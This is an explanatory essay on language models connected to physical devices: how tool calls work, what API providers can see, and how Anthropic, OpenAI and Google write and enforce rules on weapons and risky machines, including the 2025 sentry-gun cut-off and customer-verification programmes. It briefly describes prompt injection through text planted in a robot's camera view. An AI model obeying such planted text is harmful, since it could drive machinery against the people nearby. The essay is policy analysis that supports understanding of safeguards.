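# Language models connected to hardware: what a provider can see, forbid and stop through its API

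## How a remote language model comes to control a machine

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text and, in newer versions, to speech and pictures as well. The strongest models run on servers belonging to the companies that built them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people use these models through a chat window, but programmers can also use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider. The person or firm that builds something on the API is the developer.

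The developer's program can also control physical devices. It may run on a laptop connected by cable to a motor, on the computer beside a microscope, or on a chip in a talking toy. When the model's output leads to physical action by a device, the result is a hardware integration, and whoever runs the machine, whether the developer or a customer, is its operator. Text, sound and sometimes pictures pass through the provider's servers, but the provider cannot directly observe the machine.

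This matters because the ability to turn a mount towards a spoken direction is as useful for aiming a gun as for watering a flower bed. Capabilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends are usually called dual use. People who worry about them disagree over who should be in charge. Some want the provider to publish rules and close the accounts of those who break them, and some want it to approve risky projects before they start. Others would hold whoever makes and operates the machine responsible, and governments expect to set the limits on their own use. Much of the disagreement depends on what information reaches the provider and what stays where the machine is.

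### One trip round the loop

A language model cannot turn a motor by itself. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, explains why: generative AI produces content in response to an input, and it has to be part of a larger system before it can operate anything. (Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants a ban on its use in weapons, but the explanation holds for any device.)

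A model connects to the larger system through tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, defines a tool as any piece of functionality that the developer tells the model it has access to. The developer supplies the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the values it needs. If a request requires the tool, the model returns a tool call, which is a structured message containing the tool's name and the filled-in values. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a training unit, states that the developer's program, not the model, runs the code and passes the output back to the model.

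Suppose a hobbyist has put a garden sprinkler on a motorised mount, with a microphone beside it. She writes a short program that declares two tools: `turn_to`, which takes an angle in degrees, and `water`, which takes a number of seconds. Then she says, "Give the tomatoes a couple of minutes."

| Step | What happens | What reaches the provider | What stays on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The program sends her recorded words, a standing instruction ("the tomatoes are at 40 degrees") and the descriptions of the two tools | All of that | The code behind the tools, the motor, the valve, everything the microphone missed |
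| Tool call | The model answers with `turn_to`, 40 degrees | The call, because the provider's servers produced it | Nothing yet |
| Action | The program checks the angle, if she wrote a check, and drives the motor | Nothing | The movement, any fault, anybody standing in the way |
| Result | The program sends back a line of text such as "done, now at 40 degrees" | That line | How the program arrived at it |
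| Next answer | The model calls `water` for 120 seconds and, after another result, replies that the tomatoes are done | The call, the result and the reply | The water and where it landed |

OpenAI divides the same loop into five steps, and the developer is solely responsible for running the code. In its example, a question about the weather in Paris, the program's second request contains the tool definition, the original question, the model's call and the result. The provider's servers therefore process a running transcript of the session rather than isolated commands.

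How much the provider can learn from that transcript depends on how the hobbyist wrote her program. OpenAI tells developers to write detailed function names and descriptions, and to ask whether an intern could use the function correctly from these alone. Anyone who follows this advice sends the provider a fairly clear description of the device. But OpenAI also tells developers to leave out values that the program already has, and to merge functions that always run one after the other. The hobbyist could therefore replace both tools with a single `water_bed` and keep the angles in her own code, simply to make the program tidier and not to hide anything. OpenAI's servers would then process a bed number but no angles.

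The program also determines what result the model receives. Google's tutorial *Task orchestration* has the model direct an imaginary robot arm to pick up a blue block and place it in an orange bowl. The functions only print lines such as "Closing gripper", and after each one the program sends the model a message reading "success", regardless of what happened. In the sample output, the model finishes by reporting that it has completed the task. The same program would have produced the same messages with a real arm, which is partly why a provider finds this kind of traffic so hard to interpret.

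In Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the developer's program keeps a connection open to Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for directing robots, and sends it sound and up to one picture a second. The developer marks physical actions as "blocking", so that the next step waits until the robot has finished. Pictures alone don't trigger a response, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest frame every second with a short written prompt that forces a decision, such as carrying on or moving to the next step. The provider receives views of the room, a list of everything the robot can do and, in Google's sample, an instruction that begins "You are a robot controller."

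Even with a video feed, a model can misjudge what is happening. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five bands by how far a task had progressed, and that competing models did worse. The model scored 91.3% on finding the exact moment of an event, such as a cup becoming full. It also sees images only if the developer chooses to send them.

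The device also does not have to contact the provider itself. OpenAI's *ElatoAI* (2025) explains how to build a talking device around a small, cheap chip called the ESP32. The audio passes through a server that the developer runs, and that server calls OpenAI. LiveKit, which sells software for voice agents, advertises a similar separation, in which the agent exchanges audio without any information about whether a browser, a phone or a chip is at the other end. This is convenient for a smart speaker, but it gives the provider one less clue about what its model is attached to.

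### Where the model sits

The sprinkler uses run-time control, in which the machine calls the model over the API while it operates. Every spoken command passes through the provider, and if the provider closes the account, the sprinkler immediately stops responding to speech. The provider can see and stop more under run-time control than under any other way of combining a model with a machine.

Control through a remote model is also slow. The ElatoAI recipe lists a round trip of under two seconds, which is fast enough for conversation but far too slow to keep a walking robot upright. Developers therefore tend to have the remote model choose the steps of a task and a local system control the movement. Hansen and Xu describe ER 2 as a "high-level brain" that hands motor execution to a lower-level model or to the robot's own navigation software. The provider's servers may process an instruction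 to fetch a snack, while the signals that move the robot's legs never leave the robot.

With build-time help, the model assists in writing the machine's software, and the software then runs without it. Anthropic has tested how far this goes with a robot dog. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the company divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Anthropic's model Claude succeeded in about half the time the other team took. In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, largely dispensed with the human programmers. AI Beat (2026) gives the figures for the four tasks that everyone had completed:

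| Who did the programming | Time |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, working alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Human team with the older Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Human team without a model | 361 minutes |

The exact ratio deserves little weight because there were only two teams of four, and they were learning the robot as they went. Still, it is clear enough that a newcomer to robotics no longer needs months of study to get a machine moving. Precise movement was harder. Benzinga quotes Anthropic's warning that language models are far from having solved robotics, since Opus 4.7 could get the robot dog into position behind the ball but could not steer the ball back.

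With build-time help, the provider handles the code, the error messages and probably many questions about the hardware while the program is being written. Once the program works, the machine makes no more requests, so closing the account does not change how it behaves.

One project can also move from run-time control to build-time help within an afternoon. Anthropic reports that Claude aligned a laser in a laboratory by making one adjustment at a time and checking a camera image to see how the beam had moved. Claude then wrote what it had learned into a fixed script, which aligned the laser with a single command and no reasoning at each step. The provider would see the early work as a long conversation about a laser. Each later alignment could appear as a single line, or not appear at all if the script ran without the model.

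In the remaining arrangement, the model runs on the device, without the provider's servers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that many robots have to work without an internet connection or cannot tolerate the delay. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) documents one such model, which takes in written instructions, camera images and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs numbers that drive the joints. Its skill varies a lot from robot to robot. With the most training time per task that Google tested, it succeeded 53.3% of the time on one type of robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor.

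Google cannot monitor this model through an API while it runs, and it recommends that users add safeguards in the robot, including controllers that avoid collisions and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Google does control who gets the model, and for now it has limited access to a group of trusted testers. A company that publishes an open-weights model, whose files anyone can download and run, also gives up control over who gets it.

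### What people build, and the kits that providers supply

Most known hardware integrations are ordinary, and many began with the providers' own sample code. Google opened ER 2 to all developers on 30 July 2026. Its published examples include a program that sends Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack, and a beginner's exercise for a small "pan-tilt" robot, which swivels from side to side and tips up and down. The sprinkler mount would be similar to the pan-tilt robot. A Google tutorial on DEV Community shows how to give a desk robot called Reachy Mini a voice and a view of its surroundings, and readers who don't own the robot can run the project in a simulator.

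OpenAI also created *Open Realtime API Embedded*, a collection of links for running its live speech service on small devices, in November 2024. Espressif, which makes the ESP32, maintains its own demonstration. Its *ESP-WebRTC Real-Time Communication Solution* describes how the demonstration opens a voice session with OpenAI in which spoken commands trigger function calls, following the same loop as the sprinkler example.

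On 27 August 2026 Anthropic launched the Model Hardware Standard, a common way of describing laboratory and factory equipment to an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools). Each device gets software with simple commands for reading and setting values. Its owner can add notes in plain language, such as the weight of a robot arm, and the software turns these into a reference file that also lists the safety limits in force. The standard works with any model, not only Claude. Only a handful of companies had access at the launch, though Anthropic intends to make the standard open source (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*).

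Early users are research groups and instrument makers, and they use both run-time control and build-time help. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction as it runs and halts it at the right moment. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that brings a laser back to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before. Anthropic chose to publish these successes, so they give little idea of how often such projects fail. It does mention one difficulty at Genentech, where foam in the protein samples caused errors and the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise a physical problem rather than a software bug.

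Anthropic also says that many developers already use Claude Code, its programming tool, with individual pieces of equipment, and that Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers used in many hobby projects, is adding support for the standard. Anthropic is still working on a plan for physical safety that would extend its rules and enforcement against misuse. Because providers are inviting people to connect motors, they can't treat a connected motor as a warning sign.

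### The sentry gun of January 2025

The most often cited case in this debate used OpenAI's Realtime API, the speech service that the hobby kits also use. An engineer posting as STS 3D had built a gun mount at home. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* reproduces an Ars Technica article that traces the project. In August 2024 the engineer began posting videos of a motorised swivel chair. By November the chair had become the base of a sentry gun that could turn quickly and fire. The video that spread was posted in January 2025 and showed the gun responding to speech.

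In the video, the engineer tells the system that "we're under attack from the front left and front right" and asks it to respond accordingly. The mount turns and the rifle fires towards the nearby walls, then a cheerful voice offers further help. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* describes the rounds as apparent blanks, and Ars Technica found only blanks and simulated lasers in the engineer's videos.

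OpenAI's Realtime API interpreted speech and returned directions that the gun turret could follow, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. The engineer's own hardware turned the mount and fired the rifle, and had done both on video before the speech link appeared. The press label "ChatGPT-powered" therefore wrongly suggests that the model did the aiming. Ars Technica called the model a "fancy, overwrought voice-activated remote control" for an impressive mount. None of these accounts lists the functions that the engineer declared, so what OpenAI's servers received is partly guesswork.

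OpenAI added picture input to the Realtime API only in August 2025 (*Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, 2025), so the January session carried speech and text but no camera images. The model was very probably turning the engineer's words into angles, much as the sprinkler's model turned "tomatoes" into 40 degrees. A copy of the project today could also send pictures, and it would have a stronger model, GPT-Realtime-2, the current speech model, which *OpenAI WebRTC Audio Session, now with document context* (Willison, 2026) dates to May 2026.

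OpenAI cut off the engineer's access, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reported on 9 January 2025. The company told the news site Futurism that it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had told the developer to stop before Futurism got in touch. It cited its usage policies, which forbid customers to use its models to build or operate weapons, or to automate some kinds of system that people's safety depends on. STS 3D did not answer Futurism's request for comment. Cummings points out that the cut-off came soon after OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to counter threats from the air.

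OpenAI's statement does not make clear how the company found out. "Proactively" could mean that something in the traffic drew its attention, or that an employee had seen the video. Gizmodo took it to mean the video, though the statement as quoted does not mention one. If Gizmodo is right, the episode shows that OpenAI could act quickly on a weapon its builder had publicized, but not whether it would have noticed one its builder had kept private.

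## The case for open access under rules the provider enforces

The engineer who built the sentry gun did not have to tell OpenAI what the account was for, and once OpenAI objected, it could end the connection without asking a court or a regulator. The large providers chose this arrangement. They publish rules on how customers may use their models, let almost anyone sign up, and warn, restrict or ban those who break the rules.

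OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for an answer. Two weeks later it stopped asking them to register applications at all, and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual checks.

The argument for open access starts from dual use. A provider that refused every request to turn a motor would block sprinklers as well as guns, so providers write rules about uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, does not exclude any industry outright. An arms manufacturer could use Claude to answer staff questions about holiday pay, but a toy company could not use it to design a working gun. OpenAI expresses the same attitude more warmly, writing, "We assume the very best of our users."

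Anthropic's rules also bind developers on the API, customers who get Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, and people who use products built on Claude. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company can therefore breach the rules through its own customers' actions. A firm selling a voice-controlled robot would be wise to copy Anthropic's bans into its own terms.

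### What Anthropic forbids, and what it allows with conditions

Anthropic forbids some uses, including weapons, whatever precautions the customer takes. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) covered weapons in a single line about making, designing and distributing them. The current version has a whole section, which also covers hardware adapted to deliver destructive force and software for testing or operating weapons, including software that picks targets or controls firing. Customers may not mount weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned machines either. The software clause alone would rule out the sentry gun of January 2025, regardless of the ammunition it used.

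For other machines Anthropic sets conditions. These are new. Anthropic's earlier rules for high-risk uses concerned advice and decisions in fields such as law, health and finance, and in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) the company explained that they covered only consumer-facing uses and not dealings between businesses. The physical rules have no such carve-out, so a factory is as much in scope as a living room. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without a human approving it and the equipment can do at least one of six things, which Anthropic calls "High-risk Physical Actions":

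- move through shared space, as a car, boat, drone or mobile robot does where people may be about
- apply enough force to injure someone, for example with an arm, a press, a lift or a powered door
- control dangerous energy or materials, such as flames, high voltage, strong lasers or toxic chemicals
- act on the human body, for instance by changing a drug dose or moving a surgical instrument
- control safety systems, such as alarms, fire suppression, emergency shut-offs or locks that could trap a person
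- run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt workers or the public, even indirectly, as contaminated food would

Anyone the rules cover must have a "qualified individual" who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes, or the connection to Anthropic's servers fails, the machine must stop or hold a safe state. A drone, for example, needs to hold a safe state because it would fall if it cut its motors. Limits on speed, force, temperature, dose or operating area must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, where a wrong answer from the model cannot override them.

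Anthropic gives no figures for any of these limits, and the laws on vehicles, aircraft, medical devices, machinery and workplaces still apply. Anthropic also asks developers to consider, before they connect anything, what could go wrong, how many people it could affect and how much control they would keep. That includes the risk of prompt injection, where someone plants text in the model's input to redirect it. For a robot with a camera, the planted text could be a sign on a wall.

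The rest of the document strongly suggests that "individual" means a human, which would rule out a second AI system that watches a video feed and cuts the power. Anthropic's heading for the requirement begins "Human control", and its definition of a minor is "any individual under the age of 18 years old". *AI has feelings?*, in the Hindustan Times, also describes the rule as requiring a qualified human, though it ties the rule to the Model Hardware Standard, while the policy covers any equipment that meets the test. "Qualified" is vaguer. For people who check advice, Anthropic defines it as having the training or experience to judge the output in that field and any licence the law requires, but it does not repeat the definition for people who watch machines.

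Anthropic exempts four kinds of use from the physical rules. The first is household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits, if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. The second is code, routes and commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. The third is equipment that only measures or reports, and the fourth is laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments. The fourth exemption probably covers the DNA-copying reaction at the University of Washington, which runs inside a closed machine.

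### A household robot, a warehouse cart and a drone

A household robot moves around people, so it can do the first thing on Anthropic's list, and whether it is in scope depends on the household exemption. A robot vacuum that bumps into ankles seems to qualify for the exemption. Anthropic presumably means something more ordinary by "worst possible outcome" than the literal sense, which would rule out even a robot vacuum, since people can trip over it. A robot with an arm strong enough to carry a pan of boiling water is plainly in scope. Its owner would need a qualified individual who could stop it at any moment, an odd requirement for a family that bought the robot to tidy up while everyone is out. Anthropic does not require the person to be in the same room, so watching through a camera may be enough.

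The exemption fits home-made machines awkwardly, since they have no manufacturer unless the builder counts as one. The sprinkler mount avoids this problem because watering tomatoes is not one of the six actions, so the hobbyist has nothing extra to do.

A warehouse cart that Claude steers among workers is a clearer case, because it could pin someone against a shelf. The warehouse would need a supervisor able to see the carts and halt them, carts that stop when the network drops, and a speed cap in each cart's own motor controller. An instruction telling Claude never to exceed walking pace would not count as a limit, because it would work only if the model followed it. Instead of these three measures, the warehouse could have a qualified person approve every route before a cart sets off. Anthropic does not set how many carts one supervisor may watch, so putting one person in charge of sixty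 might meet the wording of the requirement but not serve its purpose.

The rules fit less well if Claude writes the cart's navigation program once and the cart then runs it alone. The exemption applies if a qualified engineer has reviewed the code. Otherwise the physical rules seem to apply in full, but a requirement to stop whenever the connection is lost makes little sense for a cart that never connects. Anthropic seems to have written these rules with run-time control in mind.

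An unarmed drone that photographs roofs needs the same kind of controls as the cart. Once somebody arms it, no supervisor or stop button makes the project acceptable. The exemptions relax only the physical-action rules, so code that aims or releases a weapon breaks the ban even if an engineer has checked every line. The policy's one exception is that Anthropic may agree to different restrictions in a contract with a government.

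### How OpenAI and Google divide the same cases

OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, has one line on weapons, which bans developing, procuring or using them and explicitly includes conventional weapons. OpenAI has no rules written for connected devices, and its own summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists none. The closest rule bans automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It covers steps that materially affect a person's safety, and OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, medicine and "product safety components".

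The list of areas is open-ended, so a warehouse may or may not be on it. If it is, OpenAI's rule is in one respect stricter than Anthropic's, because it calls for a person to review actions, and nobody can review every turn of a cart's wheels. Anthropic asks for a person who can interrupt the cart, which a warehouse can provide.

Google's terms for robots mostly set out who bears the risk. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, warn that Google has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot and that the models may behave unpredictably. Developers agree to run their hardware safely and "completely at your own risk", and to keep the models out of safety-critical work. Google defines such work to include healthcare, transportation and any setting where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property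 damage.

That definition could cover even a robot arm that drops a vase, since it has damaged property. Applied strictly, it would rule out the warehouse cart that Anthropic would permit under supervision. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) names no required hardware for the model, which any developer can use. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that its models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature. Google also bars developers from using its API in products that people under 18 are likely to use, so a talking toy for children could not run on it.

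Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific about weapons, with no clause on them. It forbids content that facilitates violence, violent extremism or illegal activity, but allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. An armed drone built to attack people would break the policy. It is much less clear whether the policy forbids a home-made sentry gun that fires blanks at a wall, in a place where owning the rifle is legal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules can be applied without deciding whether the builder meant any harm.

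| Device | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (robotics models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot strong enough to hurt someone | Allowed with a qualified person able to stop it, a safe state and independent limits | No rule for devices as such; human review if the action is high-stakes | At the developer's own risk, and barred if the work counts as safety-critical |
| Warehouse cart among workers | Allowed on the same conditions | Human review, if a warehouse counts as a sensitive area | Barred on a strict reading |
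| Armed drone | Banned | Banned, unless OpenAI approves a national-security use | No weapons clause; the ban on facilitating violence would apply to an attack |

Smaller companies may set different limits. ConductAtlas' *Lethal Weapon Function Prohibition* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Groq, which sells fast access to AI models. The clause bars customers from using the service to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". An armed drone whose pilot approves each shot would not break that clause, although it might break others. ConductAtlas captured the wording in July 2026 and has not checked it against the version that Groq published later. A developer whom OpenAI turns away can try other providers, so one provider's ban does not determine what the whole market allows.

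### The powers behind the rules

The providers have given themselves wide powers to enforce these rules. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to slow, suspend or end a customer's access if it learned of a violation. It can now do so if it only suspects one, and it can also start with a warning. Opening a new account after a ban is also a violation. Separate safeguards can block an answer as the model produces it, though Anthropic says a blocked answer does not prove that the customer broke the rules. Customers in some fields, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, can apply for looser safeguards.

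OpenAI may withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", and customers can appeal. Google's approach is more gradual. Its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes notices after a confirmed violation and possible restrictions after repeated ones, with a right of appeal. The restrictions can extend to the customer's whole Google account, which may hold years of email and photographs, so they can be a heavier penalty than losing a robotics model.

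Enforcement can also go beyond the account and involve the police. *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a Protos article openly hostile to the company, relays a report by The Verge that in September 2026 Anthropic passed a customer's messages to the police. The customer, a woman in Florida, faces up to 15 years in prison under a law on written threats. Her case did not involve hardware, but a provider could pass on a conversation about arming a drone in the same way.

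Providers use these powers on a fairly large scale. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. No government licensed those customers beforehand or had to order the bans.

### Weapons work that a provider noticed

The best argument for giving the provider this role comes from weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

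In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country ran three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a group of missile variants that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code. It test-fired the guided rocket, apparently without success. The Russian cases included freelancers working on a swarm of drones that would navigate and crash into targets on their own.

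Governments have usually learned about such programmes late, by watching launches, seizing shipments and taking apart recovered wreckage. Investigators can trace a part from a fragment of a guidance unit, but only after someone has built and fired the weapon. Anthropic could see the guidance code and the range the cell hoped to reach while the cell was still working on the code. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

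The advances that make models useful to a weapons builder also create this record. Anthropic says that improving any step in finding and striking a target has typically required skilled analysts or engineers. A group that replaces its engineers with a hosted model has to explain its problem to the model, which sends the explanation to the provider's servers. The incentive to replace engineers this way is growing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would have been much worse at optimising drone or missile software.

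This is good evidence that a provider can find serious weapons work, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens, because Anthropic chose the cases and described them itself, and nobody outside the company can count the projects it missed. The Yemeni cell also got as far as a launch. Even so, no other party in this debate, whether a robot maker, a factory inspector or a government buying models for its own use, could have read the cell's code as the cell wrote it.

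### Rules about facts that no request contains

The main objection is to the physical rules rather than the weapons ban, because the physical rules depend on circumstances the provider cannot see. When the cart asks Claude for its next move, the request might contain a map, a list of orders and a function called `go_to_aisle`. The provider cannot tell from this whether a supervisor is watching, whether the supervisor is qualified, whether the stop button works, or whether the speed cap is in the motor controller or only in the instructions. The exemptions have the same weakness, since an enclosed instrument and an open bench can produce identical messages. So can a device that might only annoy its owner and one that might start a house fire.

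Anthropic's rules on advice are easier to police than its rules on machines. A provider can recognise that Claude is recommending a drug dose to a patient, even if it cannot tell whether a doctor checked the answer first. With machines, a violation is mostly the absence of something, such as a guard, a limit or a person, and the provider cannot see that absence in its API traffic. The policy does not require developers to send proof that the controls exist. The Model Hardware Standard could help slightly, since its reference file would give Claude a device's safety limits. But the file comes from the owner's side, and Anthropic could not check it against the machine.

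Defenders of the rules can reply that they work mostly by informing developers, which doesn't require detecting violations. Someone who connects a model to a laboratory heater usually wants to avoid a fire but may never have considered what the heater does when the internet fails. That person can learn what to build from a short list of controls. Many accidents come from this kind of oversight, and an honest developer will fix the problem after reading one paragraph. The rules put almost no burden on the provider, and the exemptions keep the burden small for people making harmless gadgets.

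A written rule also gives the provider solid grounds to act when it learns of a violation. If a video shows an unattended robot arm swinging near children, Anthropic can close the account because no one was supervising the arm, without having to argue that the project was irresponsible. OpenAI relied on its weapons rule in the same way against the sentry gun. The ban is also easier to defend on appeal because the developer knew the conditions from the day they signed up.

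The reply is convincing for accidents and much weaker for deliberate harm. A person who fits a weapon to a drone has no use for advice about safe states, and will not publish a video unless they want attention. The ban works against that person only if the provider notices them, and under open access the provider starts looking after the work has begun. The physical rules have also been in force only since 12 November 2026, which is too short a time to show whether honest developers read them.

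## The case for approving high-risk uses in advance

A provider can ask beforehand who the customer is and what the model will do, and refuse or set conditions if the answers are worrying, rather than wait for a violation. Supporters rarely want this for every use. The sprinkler could stay on an ordinary account, while a firm that wanted Claude to fly drones over a street market would have to apply first.

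The academic version of this idea is structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defines it as a controlled interaction between a model and its user that stops the user from doing harm or altering the model to get round the controls. Shevlane was mostly responding to people who hoped to limit harm by choosing which details of a model to publish, but argues that this fails with dual-use technology because users who know enough for the good uses also know enough for the bad ones. Control therefore has to depend on who the user is and what they want to do. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can do this by vetting users, monitoring what they do and withdrawing capabilities later.

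Suppose a company doesn't want anyone to diagnose patients with its model. It could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want to make diagnoses. Shevlane calls the second a procedural control and compares it with the screening that laboratories have to do when they make DNA to order, in case a customer is building a biological weapon. As DNA-printing machines spread, there are also calls for manufacturers to put locks on the machines themselves. Hardware integrations can likewise be controlled by screening customers' requests or by putting locks on the machines.

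### OpenAI's app review

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling access to at the time. Developers needed OpenAI's approval to build on it. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and ruled out others, such as spam. It decided case by case on sensitive uses in between, including social media posts.

OpenAI introduced and dropped this system quickly, according to the changelog of its usage policies. It added detailed case-by-case requirements on 12 March 2021, two weeks after clarifying that it would not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. A year later it reorganised the rules under the name "App Review", and in June 2022 it divided applications into categories with requirements for each. According to *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, a chapter of a Packt handbook for developers, apps needed approval before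 launch to help prevent deliberate or accidental misuse and to help OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing capacity the app would need.

From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for an answer from OpenAI, and its registration form asked for a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of under two minutes. OpenAI dropped registration too on 9 November. In an explanation that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it believed monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

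OpenAI's judgment of the review process was not neutral, because the company had a commercial interest in making its API easier to use, but it knew better than any outsider what problems the review forms had helped it find. By February 2023, its policy listed "activity that has high risk of physical harm" among the forbidden uses. Developers still had to follow that rule, but they no longer had to submit a risky machine for review.

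App Review might well have missed the sentry gun anyway, because it covered apps that were about to go live and the gun's only known user was its builder. An honest two-sentence description would surely have led to a refusal, but a private project may never have had to submit one.

### The partial return to approval

OpenAI now requires approval again in a few areas. Nobody may use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement without its review. The October 2025 version of its policy already covered national security and intelligence. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Any exception it grants applies only to that partner and that use. OpenAI expects these decisions to build up into a body of "case law".

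Since 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed approval, but companies that only build a model into their own products do not need it. A maker of talking robots can therefore sell them without approval, even though its customers speak to the model.

In cybersecurity and biology, approval works by unlocking something. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, which are programs that score requests or answers for signs of forbidden use, and these block some work that professionals legitimately do. Customers who pass a check get looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

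| Tier | What it unlocks | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming and ranking security flaws | Photo ID for individuals; legal name, address and registration number for organisations; a description of the work; basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses; writing attack tools | Organisations only: proof of a working test team or a recognised accreditation, background checks, controls on devices and networks | Two weeks, currently longer |
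| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | All of the above security controls and more, proof of permission to test such systems, and an in-depth review together with the US government | None |

Anthropic wants evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems, and each service the customer sells to others needs separate approval. Anthropic normally also requires customers to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Causing physical damage is forbidden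 in every tier, including for teams that test power grids.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is similar. In mid-2026 it offered approved defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and it offered a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for authorised attacks. A purchase does not guarantee access, because OpenAI also considers identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security community.

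According to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms for biology. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but a less capable model answers when a classifier flags a dual-use request, such as one in virology or toxicology. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program reduces the biology safeguards for approved researchers. In September 2026 the program was open by invitation only, and IntuitionLabs found that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms.

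OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have service agreements, and it examines their biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

### Proposals to check customers more widely

Banks and other financial firms have long had to establish who their clients are and what they intend, a practice called "know your customer" that was originally meant to stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes it for cloud companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI models. The companies would verify each client's identity, ask for documents about the planned project, check names against global watchlists, and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.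 The aim is to make access traceable and revocable.

Some developers have adopted a narrower form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety framework, apparently Nvidia's, that lists know-your-customer screening for "users with high output needs". Both versions depend on quantity, which makes sense if the worry is that somebody will train a dangerous model or produce disinformation in bulk. But a voice-controlled gun needs only an occasional short request, far less than a busy customer-service chatbot, so it would never trigger a volume threshold.

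Identity checks can also protect access for everyone else. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The identity checks it then planned covered consumers but not business customers, including those on the API, where most hardware projects would be.

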